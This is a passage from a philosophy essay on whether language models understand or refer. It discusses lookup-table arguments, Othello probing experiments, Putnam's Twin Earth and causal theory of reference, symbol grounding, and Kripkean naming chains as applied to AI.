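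Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but hesitates to endorse it. It seems to imply that two machines that give identical answers could differ in whether they were conscious *because* one of them was small enough. The reply is more plausible if a program's size is only evidence of how it produces its answers. The best explanation for a small program that talks well may be that it works out its answers from general knowledge, and then that process would matter rather than the size.

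Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes compactness part of the definition of intelligence. A system's score is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its complete description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't make the other's description shorter. For conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000, Block's table has 10<sup>400</sup> entries of about 1,300 bits each, or roughly 10<sup>403</sup> bits. The base-2 logarithm of 10<sup>400</sup> is also about 1,300, so the table scores 1,300 ÷ 10<sup>403</sup>, or around 10<sup>−400</sup>, compared with 0.25 for a single logic gate.

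Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit. The school method of multiplication qualifies and a multiplication table doesn't. This captures what Levesque liked about the pamphlet, but it has several weaknesses:

- An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length needs more parts for longer numbers, so Choi concludes that it computes sums without knowing addition. But a clerk could use one small circuit over and over, carrying between columns, and the clerk and circuit together would then know it.
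- The score depends on which subject we test and how finely we describe the system. The same brain gets different scores if we describe it in terms of synapses or molecules.
- Independence depends on the length of the shortest program that would produce an output, and no procedure can find that length in every case. Choi treats it as an ideal that a clever interrogator approaches.
- Someone has to be able to specify which outputs are correct. That is easy for sums and much harder for replies to "How was your weekend?"

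A program that copies whatever a user types also has a short, fixed description and an unlimited number of outputs, so by Choi's standard it knows copying perfectly. A high score shows that a system has a general rule, but following one may involve no understanding.

Choi also argues that Searle's rule book must contain a method for arithmetic because people can ask about infinitely many sums. But they can ask about only finitely many in a conversation of limited length, so Choi needs an argument about storage like Shieber's to rule out a lookup table in that case.

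### Block's two answers

Shieber reports that Block anticipated the objection about size and argued that a definition of intelligence has to hold for every logically possible machine, including those that wouldn't fit in our universe. Block added that physics might allow the machine, because matter somewhere could be infinitely divisible, and a store the size of a human head could then hold any amount of information. Shieber replies that the limit on storage based on surface area applies however finely matter divides. His reply answers the argument about physics but leaves the argument about definitions untouched, since that argument doesn't depend on what physics allows.

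Block also answers people who might repair the definition by saying that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This condition excludes the table, but only by referring to how the machine produces its replies, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism.

Shieber does add the condition, and he agrees that it isn't about behaviour. But he argues that a judge can tell from behaviour whether a machine meets it, by continuing the conversation for longer than any lookup table could sustain. Similarly, if a car drives 500 kilometres without stopping, we know that its fuel tank isn't tiny, though the size of the tank is still a fact about the inside of the car.

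So Block and Shieber can both be right. Shieber's argument makes a long conversation much better evidence that a program isn't a table, but it doesn't rescue behavioural sufficiency, which allows no condition on a machine's internal workings. The condition on storage also excludes only one kind of mindless machine, so knowing that a program isn't a table tells us little about what kind of program it is.

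### Are language models compressed tables?

Shieber's calculation also applies to language models. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits of storage. In that space, a complete table of replies would cover conversations of only about 44 characters of English, or nine words, so no language model can hold a ready-made reply to every conversation.

A model might still store an enormous number of fragments from its training texts and join them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether models work entirely by such memorising or partly by using internal representations. He proposes that a state inside a system represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes the system's behaviour reliable in varied circumstances, and the state plays a part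 in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates by it, but not when they use it to mop up spilled milk.

One of Yetman's examples is an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a GPT model sixty examples of numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the examples paired codes and names at random. Patel and Pavlick then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the distances between colours stayed the same. Memorised pairs would not help there, but the model scored 36 per cent. It was still wrong nearly two thirds of the time, although the marking was strict, with "wine" counted as a mistake if the expected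 answer was "dark red".

Some critics suggest that models use a looser table that groups similar inputs. A translation program that had never been given the word "kitty" might match it to "kitten", because the two words share several pairs of letters, and output the French *chaton*. Yetman replies that such a program already represents features of its input, in this case pairs of letters. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry, compressed picture of the web, and Yetman similarly replies that compressing text may be how a model forms its representations.

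These replies succeed partly because Yetman's definition is so easy to satisfy. Detecting pairs of letters falls far short of having an idea of a cat. Yetman takes no position on whether the representations in language models amount to understanding.

He also thinks that no behaviour can prove that a system has a representation. Suppose Maha collects her children from school by a route she has never driven. She may have a map, but she may also have tried every street or kept turning right. We would have to look in the car to find out, and researchers can similarly look inside language models.

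### A board inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, collect evidence of this kind, some of it from training. Small models sometimes spend a long time memorising their examples and then suddenly begin to get new ones right. When this happens, the model usually becomes simpler, meaning that a shorter description is enough to specify it, apparently because it has replaced a collection of stored answers with a rule.

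Their most detailed example is Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. A disc may change colour several times, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

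Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from Othello games, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to continue a game with legal moves. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which make up about a quarter of the possible games. On tests that included the missing games, 99.98 per cent of that copy's moves were legal, according to Yetman.

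Li and colleagues then tested whether the model represents the board internally. They trained small programs called probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, using only the numbers inside the model as it processed a game. Simple probes did badly. More complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, but a complex probe might compute the board itself from information that the model never uses in that way.

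Neel Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, since the model has to predict moves for each player in turn. Simple probes then classified almost every square correctly. Such a probe only multiplies the model's internal numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results, which isn't enough to work out the flips, so the model must already have done that.

Both teams also changed the numbers that seemed to stand for a particular disc. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board, even when they were illegal on the board produced by the actual moves. In this respect the model resembles the café program, which used one stored number for every later count, rather than the table made from that program.

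Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about generalising from this result. Othello has fixed rules and only three possible states for each square, unlike almost everything people talk about. Towards the end of a game, the model seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board, perhaps because simpler shortcuts worked well enough by then. They think large language models contain a similar mixture of memorised passages, shortcuts and more general structures. We should therefore ask which of these a model uses for a given task.

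Calling what the Othello model has "state-of-the-world understanding" seems generous. The experiment is strong evidence that the model keeps track of positions rather than looking up moves in a list. But one version of the model learned only from games a computer had generated by choosing random legal moves. Nobody had played those games, and there were no discs or boards for the moves to refer to.

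## The argument that words refer only through contact with the world

A list of random Othello moves can't refer to discs that never existed. In the opening chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that words can also fail to refer to things that do exist, if the right causal connection is missing. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Ludwig, 1992) sets out the argument step by step.

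An ant crawls across a beach, and its track happens to look like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The track isn't a picture of Churchill, even if it matches an artist's drawing line for line, so resemblance is not enough for reference. Words don't even resemble what they refer to, so their shape can't be enough either, and an ant that traced the letters of "Churchill" wouldn't have named him.

Putnam argues that mental images and words in the mind don't refer by their own nature either. He calls the opposite view magical thinking, because it leaves reference unexplained. Suppose someone on a planet without trees finds a sheet of paper with spilled paint that looks just like a tree. They may then have exactly the mental image that you have when you think of a tree, but it isn't an image of a tree. Someone who knows no Japanese might memorise a Japanese speech from the radio and repeat it silently,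 and hypnosis might even make them feel that they understand it when they don't. In Putnam's view, these people lack causal contact with the relevant things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls his condition a "causal constraint", under which a term refers to an object only if an appropriate causal connection links the two.

### A Turing test for reference

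Putnam imagines a version of Turing's game meant to test whether a machine's words refer to things as ours do. His machine converses as well as a person, but it has no eyes, ears or limbs, and its program couldn't use them if someone attached them. It can talk beautifully about the scenery of New England, yet it couldn't recognise an apple tree or a cow. Putnam thinks its words refer to nothing. Two such machines, connected to each other, would go on conversing even if the rest of the world disappeared.

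We connect words with the world in two ways. *Language entry rules* take us from experience to words, as when we see an apple and say "I see an apple". *Language exit rules* take us from words to actions other than speaking, as when someone says "I'm going to buy some apples" and goes to the shop. The machine has only rules that lead from words to more words. The Lisbon porter is in the same position with Finnish. If his card gave the reply to a note about smoke in the corridor, he would copy out the right advice but not act on it himself.

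Putnam adds that the machine's conversation wouldn't change if apples ceased to exist. That can't be the whole reason its words don't refer. If a star a thousand light years away exploded last night, no astronomer will say anything different for a thousand years, but the star's name still refers to it. The astronomers have at least received light from the star, while the machine has never received any from an apple.

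Ludwig objects to how Putnam argues for the causal theory. In the examples of the spilled paint and the Japanese speech, Putnam assumes that everything in a person's conscious mind could stay the same while their words and images referred to nothing. Ludwig argues that if that were possible, we couldn't know what our own words meant, because we could judge only from what goes through our minds. He doesn't think the causal theory itself has this consequence. The sealed machine avoids the problem, since Putnam's verdict on it doesn't depend on what it experiences. But the machine may lack a mind as well as contact with apples, so the example can't show by itself which of the two matters.

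The computer scientist John McCarthy heard Putnam lecture on these ideas and told him in 1979 that he wasn't convinced there was a real problem about reference. He thought we could study how a drawing resembles a president without asking about anyone's intentions, and so explain when people will see a picture in a cloud or an ink blot. He considered it a mistake to ask what a symbol refers to in isolation, because a long series of symbols almost never has more than one interpretation. He cited cryptography as evidence, saying he knew of no coded message with two different lengthy readings when the key was much shorter than the message.

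McCarthy's theory of resemblance would explain why we see Churchill in the sand, but Putnam can accept that and still deny that the track refers to him. The point about long texts is more serious, because if only one interpretation fits everything a speaker says, perhaps the words alone determine what the speaker is talking about.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. Instead of H<sub>2</sub>O, its lakes and rain contain a liquid with a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell the two apart. A crew from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth the word means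 XYZ.

In 1750, nobody on either planet knew any of this chemistry. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth had the same beliefs, feelings and habits of speech. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless referred to H<sub>2</sub>O and his counterpart's to XYZ. If a spaceship secretly left a barrel of XYZ in Oscar's yard, and he tasted it and said "This is water", he would be wrong, although his counterpart could say the same words about the same barrel and be right.

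We can turn this into an argument about functions:

1. Two speakers could give the same verbal responses to anything that anyone said to them.
2. One of them could still refer to H<sub>2</sub>O by "water", and the other to XYZ.
3. If a function from strings of words to strings of words fixed what a speaker refers to, speakers with the same function would refer to the same things.
4. Therefore no such function fixes reference.

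The conclusion applies to finite functions, computable functions and uncomputable ones, so a more powerful machine wouldn't help.

Adding more inputs and outputs doesn't determine what a word refers to either. Both Oscars say "water" when they see a full glass, and both then drink from it. Block's robot, whose table covers everything it could see, hear and do, would behave the same way on both planets. We could also include a speaker's internal states. Davies (1986), in *Some Relations between Semantically Coupled Languages and Machines*, models a language user with two functions, one from sets of internal states to expressions and another from expressions to sets of internal states. The functions needn't be inverses, because what a sentence brings to mind may differ from what would lead us to say it. But the two Oscars could share both functions, and their words would still refer to different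 liquids.

Twin Earth also provides a very long text with two interpretations, since everything that people on Earth had written in English by 1750 could have been about XYZ. McCarthy might reply that these interpretations barely differ, because on both the text is about the clear liquid in the lakes. That would be fair for this example, but other arguments involve reinterpreting every word at once.

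The premise that the speakers match is easy to defend, because the argument needs only two people who speak alike. It doesn't matter that Oscar, whose body is largely water, couldn't have an exact duplicate on a planet without any. Putnam also has a version in which molybdenum is as common on Twin Earth as aluminium is here, and people there make pots out of it and call it "aluminium". Someone who knows nothing about metals could be in the same state of mind on either planet. This version depends on other speakers who can tell the metals apart, whereas in 1750 nobody could tell the liquids apart.

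It is more reasonable to doubt that Oscar's word already excluded XYZ in 1750. Putnam thinks it did, because when we point to a glass and say "This is water", we mean whatever is the same liquid as this and as most of the other stuff we call water. Finding out what is the same liquid may take a great deal of science, so Oscar could be wrong before anyone was able to correct him. An opponent can reply that "water" used to cover any clear, drinkable liquid that filled lakes, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. "Jade", for example, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people kept using it for both after chemists had distinguished them. But Putnam needs only one word that works the way he describes, and his account is convincing for "gold", since people worried about fake gold long before they knew about atoms.

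Twin Earth establishes less than the test for reference was supposed to. It shows that a speaker's verbal responses don't determine *what* the speaker refers to. But both Oscars have had contact all their lives with the liquid they call "water", and both refer to something, so the example leaves open whether a speaker without such contact could refer to anything.

### What the two Oscars share

Putnam traces the trouble to two traditional assumptions. One is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. By a psychological state he means a "narrow" one, which doesn't require anything to exist except the person in it. Being jealous of your neighbour is not narrow, because it requires a neighbour. If the Oscars are in the same narrow state but their words have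 different extensions, the two assumptions can't both be true.

Putnam gives up the first, and concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". But he points out that we could instead give up the second and say that the Oscars share a narrower kind of meaning, which picks out different liquids in different surroundings. The word "here" already works like this, since it means the same to speakers in Lisbon and Helsinki, but they use it to refer to different cities. We could even treat such a meaning as another function, whose input is the speaker's surroundings and whose output is what the word refers to.

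The narrower meaning is useful for explaining what people do. If both Oscars are thirsty, both go to the well, and it would be odd to explain their actions differently. There are also separate reasons to think that meaning involves more than reference. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in meaning even if they apply to the same animals. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that names of fictional characters are meaningful without referring to anyone real. The logician Gottlob Frege dealt with such cases by distinguishing a word's sense from its reference.

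If narrow meaning is enough for understanding, a language model might understand words it has never connected with anything in the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the "stochastic parrot" argument against language models works only if meaning depends on reference to the outside world. One alternative is conceptual role semantics, which identifies a word's meaning with the part it plays in thinking and inference. The paper doubts that this theory applies to language models, because the patterns in their output don't come from the kind of processing the theory describes.

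The Oscars share more than a way of talking. Both can tell a glass of water from a glass of milk, and both know what to do with water. A machine that matched only their conversation would have neither ability. So even if the Oscars have the same narrow meaning in mind, we would need a further argument to show that the machine has it too.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read its output. He imagines someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of meaningless marks, finds more meaningless marks, and looks those up in turn. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round because the learner never reaches the meaning of any word.

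Learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary is very hard if Chinese is the learner's second language. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, but they already know another language and a great deal about the world. Codebreakers also know what people write messages about, which weakens McCarthy's comparison with cryptography. Harnad thinks the task is impossible if Chinese is the learner's first language, and that a machine with only symbols is in this position.

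The standard answer in 1990 was that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad replies that this hides nearly all the work. A camera doesn't pick out horses, and to say how a system could do so is to solve much of the problem of how thinking works. His own proposal has three layers:

- An *iconic* representation is an internal copy of the shape that a thing casts on the senses. By comparing these copies, we can tell that two horses differ.
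- A *categorical* representation keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else we might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features if something told it when it was wrong. The word "horse" attaches to this representation.
- A *symbolic* representation combines words that are already grounded. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes.

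Someone who had learned about horses and stripes could recognise a zebra at first sight. So on Harnad's account we need contact with some things, but not with everything we have a word for.

Harnad suggests testing whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. This is still a test of behaviour, but it covers referential competence, which typed conversation mostly leaves out. It can't determine whether "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O or to XYZ, its counterpart on Twin Earth. XYZ casts the same shapes on the retina as H<sub>2</sub>O, so both Oscars would form the same representations and pass the same tests. Harnad's mechanism explains how Oscar finds water, but the word refers to H<sub>2</sub>O because of Oscar's history.

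### Putting the room inside a robot

Supporters of the robot reply to Searle's Chinese room argument want to put the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that the program controls something like seeing, walking and eating. If the man in the room doesn't know the word for "hamburger", they would let the system see some hamburgers.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, says that anyone who gives the robot reply already concedes that thinking isn't only manipulating symbols, since they add causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He follows the same kind of rules as before and still doesn't know what any of the symbols mean. In his view, the sensors only give him more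 symbols to work on.

Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but he thought Searle had ruled out only one kind of causal connection, the kind that passes through a man in the robot's head. It doesn't follow that other kinds would fail too, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which kind was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later argued instead that a man who comes between one symbol and the next stops the system from running the program at all. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. Tim Crane thinks that if Searle began to act among Chinese people instead of just memorising rules, he would soon realise what the symbols meant.

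The robot's symbols could refer to things even if Searle, inside the robot, doesn't know what they refer to. Oscar didn't know in 1750 that his word "water" referred to H<sub>2</sub>O, and on Putnam's view he didn't need to. In the same way, a symbol could refer to hamburgers because hamburgers in front of the camera regularly produce it. But it is much harder to believe that Searle understands the symbol, so causal contact may be enough for reference without being enough for understanding.

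Receiving "only more symbols" may not distinguish robots from people. When a person sees a hamburger, the retina sends the brain electrical pulses that look nothing like it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil says that Searle's argument would equally show that brains can't understand, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Searle answers that brains have causal powers that produce understanding, and that a program doesn't have these powers merely by being a program. He leaves it to scientists to find out what else might have them.

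Searle also considers a robot that behaves just like a person and whose computer simulates every synapse of a human brain. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with a mind until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He contrasts it with dogs and monkeys, which we credit with minds partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. That contrast gives us a reason to be more confident about dogs than about robots, but it doesn't show that the robot understands nothing, because a complete explanation of a dog's behaviour in terms of its nerve cells wouldn't lead us to conclude that dogs have no minds.

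### Which cause is the right one?

Many things help cause a child to learn the word "cat". In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) notes that someone who points at a cat could be pointing at the cat, an animal, a flea or a colour. The causes of our uses of "gold" likewise include jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as the metal. Müller argues, following Putnam's later work, that only the speaker's intention to refer to a particular thing can determine which of these causes a word refers to.

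Müller poses a dilemma for the theory that the mind is a computer. If the mind computes with symbols that already have meaning, the theory's defenders must assume that we are born with meaningful symbols. If the symbols have no meaning at the start, the system has no beliefs, interests or desires either, so it can't intend to refer to anything and can never begin to ground its symbols. Müller thinks the Chinese room makes the machine's position look better than it is. The man in the room understands his English instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and may want to learn it, while a computer starts without any of this. He suggests that desire may be what distinguishes people from computers.

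Müller is right that contact alone doesn't determine what a word refers to, but intentions may not be the only thing that can narrow it down. Harnad's learner also gets corrected. Suppose it has seen one black cat and connected "cat" with the colour. That connection weakens when the learner calls a black dog a cat and someone says no, and it weakens further when a white cat turns up. The learner doesn't need to intend anything for this to work. Müller could reply that the person who corrects it has intentions, so the meaning comes from the teacher. But children also learn many words from people who already know them.

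Correction does leave some possible meanings open. Wherever there is a cat there is also the front half of a cat, so examples in which people simply say "yes" to whole cats can't show which of the two the word means. Learners may need to count cats, or pick them up, before the difference matters. Müller's argument is therefore a good objection to the idea that any causal link is enough, but it doesn't prove that a system must have intentions before it can have any meaningful symbols.

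### How much contact is enough?

The argument can't require current contact, since someone who goes blind at forty can still talk about colours, and we can refer to things that no longer exist. Contact may not even have to come before the use of a word. McCarthy wanted programs to accept names for things they had no information about, in the hope that they would get more later, like a child who hears a rhyme about the lion and the unicorn before learning that lions are real.

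The contact can also be indirect. Nobody has seen an electron without equipment, but physicists refer to electrons through the traces they leave in detectors. If contact through a detector is enough for physicists to refer to electrons, we can't dismiss a robot's contact with apples merely because it comes through a camera.

It's less clear whether a speaker needs both perception and action. Putnam says that a machine "lacking either" entry rules or exit rules is only playing with syntax, but "lacking either" could mean lacking one or lacking both. A completely paralysed person can watch an apple fall and think about it, so exit rules don't have to work all the time, though that person has usually spent years handling objects before becoming paralysed.

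A car park camera that prints "car" whenever a car drives in has only an entry rule. A pump that starts when someone types "water" has only an exit rule, and it will keep running after the well is dry. Both have some connection to what their words are about, but neither can discover that it has made a mistake. Action matters partly because it lets a system check whether it has used a word correctly. A robot with both kinds of rule could reach for a wax apple, find that it weighs too little and stop calling it an apple.

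### Models that take pictures and operate machines

Putnam's machine could not use a camera. Many current language models accept photographs and video, so his conclusion about that machine doesn't automatically apply to them. Suppose a model receives live video of a kitchen table and someone asks what fruit is on it. If it answers "An apple", the causal chain from the apple through light, a camera and the model's computation to the word is an entry rule. If it then writes "Pick up the apple" and a robot's arm does so, the step from words to action is an exit rule.

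A model that learned from photographs of apples but now receives only text has had contact with apples at most in the past. If all apples vanished tonight, its responses tomorrow would be the same, whereas the output of a model with a live camera in an orchard would change because the trees would be bare.

Tools also differ in whether they rely on other people's understanding of words. A model can order two kilos of apples from a shop's website, but the order leads to apples only because the people who run the shop know what "apples" means, so the model's exit rule depends on theirs. People order groceries this way too, but most of them could also pick an apple themselves. A robot's arm can reach the apple without anyone else understanding the word. A tool that reads a thermometer does something similar for entry, since the weather determines the number.

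*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) denies that giving a model pictures or the ability to move would ground its words as ours are grounded. It argues that once a system has encoded a picture, the picture is just more content inside the system, like the text. Adding pictures may narrow the gap between the model and the world but doesn't close it. Even a machine that combined vision, language and movement in constant feedback with its surroundings would remain ungrounded in the human sense if it only represented things and didn't experience them.

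This is close to Searle's answer to the robot reply, and it has the same weakness as an argument about reference. Brains encode pictures too. If experience makes the difference, causal links do not, and anyone who thinks so should reject Putnam's test for people as well as for machines. The paper's appeal to experiments is more useful. It cites 2024 work by Jones, Bergen and their colleague Sean Trott, who found that models with vision responded as people do to some features of pictures, but not to an object's orientation or what one can do with it. Those results concern older models and suggest incomplete referential competence rather than none.

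Some of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding". *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists five kinds that people often confuse: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing it stands for, and sensorimotor grounding links it to perception and movement. A model could have referential grounding without human-like sensorimotor grounding. The paper also argues that a lack of direct perception can't by itself settle whether a model refers, because people also learn to refer to things through testimony, books and education.

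Even with a camera, a model's words may not draw on everything a person's would. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) asks whether such "superficial" input could be enough, or whether humanlike understanding of language requires a body with rich experience of sensing and moving. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) treats words as indices that a system uses to look things up in its own perception, and whatever it can't look up there is lost. On this view, a model with a camera but no other sensors could look up "red" but not "sour" or "heavy". It would have its own entry rule for "red", but for the other two words it would have to rely on what people have written.

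A single model may therefore pass Putnam's test for some words and fail it for others. A robot that sorts fruit has good entry and exit rules for "apple", but it may have none for "thirst". Engineers also could not find out what the robot's words refer to just by examining its model. Suppose engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a model with the same design and starting numbers, and leave out chemistry books so that their photographs and texts match exactly. The finished models would be identical, and robots running them would be equally good at fetching a glass of water. If Putnam is right, each robot's word "water" would refer to the liquid on its home planet, which is what the robot would fetch there. If someone swapped the robots overnight, both would fetch the wrong liquid.

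## Whether a text-only system can inherit reference from its sources

A language model that has received only text has had no contact with any liquid, unlike the robots on Earth and Twin Earth. But the people who wrote the text had, and several philosophers think the model's words can refer to water because the writers' words did.

### Names and chains

The idea goes back to Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, the friends talk to other people, and the name eventually reaches speakers who have never met the person. Someone who has picked up the name "Feynman" this way can refer to Richard Feynman even if all they know is that he was a famous physicist, which is true of many people. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) divides this account into an event that attaches a word to a thing, a chain of people who pass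 the word on, and a speaker somewhere along the chain. The event may be a christening, or someone may attach the word with a description, as in "Let's call whoever broke this window Alfred".

Kripke adds the condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from did. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you have started a new chain, and you aren't talking about the emperor when you use the name for your pet.

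### Text with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. They imagine ants at a picnic whose track looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. Luke had never heard of the mathematician Peano until he read one short sentence about him, which was wrong because Gödel proved the result. Luke's message is therefore false, but it is still about Peano, whereas the ants' track isn't about anybody.

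Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. His one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano because of where it came from. Putnam made a similar point about the many people who can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they are mistaken, because they use "beech" for whatever the experts call beeches.

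We can set out the argument about models like this:

1. A word refers to a thing if whoever produces it belongs to a community whose use of the word traces back to that thing.
2. The people who wrote the model's training text use "Peano" in a way that traces back to Peano.
3. The model belongs to their community.
4. Therefore the model's word "Peano" refers to Peano.

A common objection is that a model receives only strings of characters, and the shape of a string can't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings in the training text have histories that connect them to things, even if the model has no access to those histories, just as Luke has no access to the history of "Peano".

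They claim only that whether the model belongs to the community is the right question to ask, not that they have proved it does. As evidence that it does, they point out that current models talk and respond much as ordinary speakers do, which makes them more like Luke than like the ants. This evidence is weak, because Block's table would talk just as well if it had come into existence by accident, uninfluenced by anyone's use of "Peano". A model is connected to our community by its training on our texts, so we have to ask whether that is the right kind of connection.

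Perhaps members of a community must draw the usual inferences from a word, such as that an elm is a tree. Models do well at that. Perhaps they must also have certain intentions, which is harder. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the demand that speakers intend a name for whoever fits their beliefs, since Luke would then be referring to Gödel. They take more seriously the weaker demand that a speaker intend, at least implicitly, to use the word as the community does. A small child can meet this condition without any idea what a community is, but ants can't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can meet it.

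Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation tank. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and turns his brainwaves into messages. He learns to use it and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would say he has joined our community and can refer to Peano. But Izzy wants to get out, and nobody doubts that he can have intentions. The example gives good reason to think speakers don't need eyes and hands to refer to distant things, but it doesn't help decide whether they need intentions.

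Putnam denied that a sealed machine's words refer, yet arguments partly due to him support the view that they do. He could reply that people who borrow "beech" from experts have learned many other words by seeing and handling things, while his machine would have to borrow every word it uses. But Izzy is in nearly the same position as the machine, so anyone who thinks that Izzy refers to apples needs some other reason to say that the machine doesn't.

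### Doing without the speaker's intention

Cappelen and Dever think philosophers have built too many facts about humans into their theories of reference. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that a bank uses to judge loan applications. When it classifies an applicant called Lucie as high risk, its output seems to be about her risk of not repaying. But SmartCredit never pointed at anything and named it, and it has no intention to use words as anyone else does, so it fails Kripke's conditions for reference.

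Cappelen and Dever propose to keep the general pattern of Kripke's account and drop the details that only people can satisfy. For the program SmartCredit, training takes the place of the christening. Programmers label thousands of old cases "high risk" or "low risk", a formula scores the program's answers against the labels, and training adjusts the program's numbers to improve the score. They say this ties the program's output to the property of being high risk.

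Cappelen and Dever give the example of a programmer called Pat, who wrongly labels three reliable borrowers as high risk. If the program's output stands for whatever all the cases with that label have in common, it means "high risk or one of those three people". If it stands for what Pat had in mind, it just means "high risk", but then the theory still depends on someone's intention, now Pat's. They suggest choosing whichever version of the theory would give the program's users the most knowledge.

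This rule makes meaning depend partly on what the users want to know. That is reasonable for deciding how to read a bank's computer, but it does not address Harnad's question about what symbols mean to the system itself.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that names and words for kinds of things can keep their reference when a model produces them, even if the model has no mental states. According to Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Koch reasons that Kripke required the speaker's intention so that later uses of a name would continue earlier ones, and that a model's design can achieve this instead because engineers design models to continue the patterns in their training text. Millière and Buckner also describe Pepp's view, which drops the intention requirement altogether because people sometimes refer to things without meaning to.

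The aardvark is a good test of Koch's view. Suppose a model's training text includes histories of Napoleon the emperor and a blog by the owner of Napoleon the aardvark. When the model writes "Napoleon ate his termites at six", no intention settles which Napoleon the sentence is about, but the blog influenced it far more than the histories did. The philosopher Gareth Evans, whom Cappelen and Dever discuss, thought that a name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. In his example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and years later the old villagers mistake a newcomer for him. At first "Turnip" still refers to the man who left, but as the villagers learn more about the newcomer, the name comes to refer to him instead.

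Evans's idea implies that the source of the model's sentence can settle which Napoleon the sentence is about. If the model confuses the two and writes that Napoleon enjoyed termites and lost at Waterloo, there may be no answer to which one it is about, but the same is true when a person confuses two people. So an intention doesn't seem necessary to settle which thing a word refers to, though it is a further question whether anything can refer at all without one.

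### Libraries and new names

Perhaps a model passes on other people's meaning without meaning anything itself. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet, as it does in every printed copy of the book. If a loose page flew into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copies would still refer to him, although nobody intended to make them. Lederman and Mahowald call the meaning of the biographer's own words basic and that of the copies derivative.

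Language models write sentences that nobody has written before, so they don't just copy text. Lederman and Mahowald analyze them by considering simpler machines. One copies single words at random from a pile of texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the machine happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words don't form a meaningful sentence, because only chance put them together. Another machine takes a whole sentence and replaces the names in it. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

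Lederman and Mahowald think a language model preserves intelligibility. It mostly produces intelligible sentences because it was trained on them, and it would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Its new sentences can therefore inherit meaning from those in its training text. Lederman and Mahowald don't define intelligibility, but they need something stronger than correct grammar, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical.

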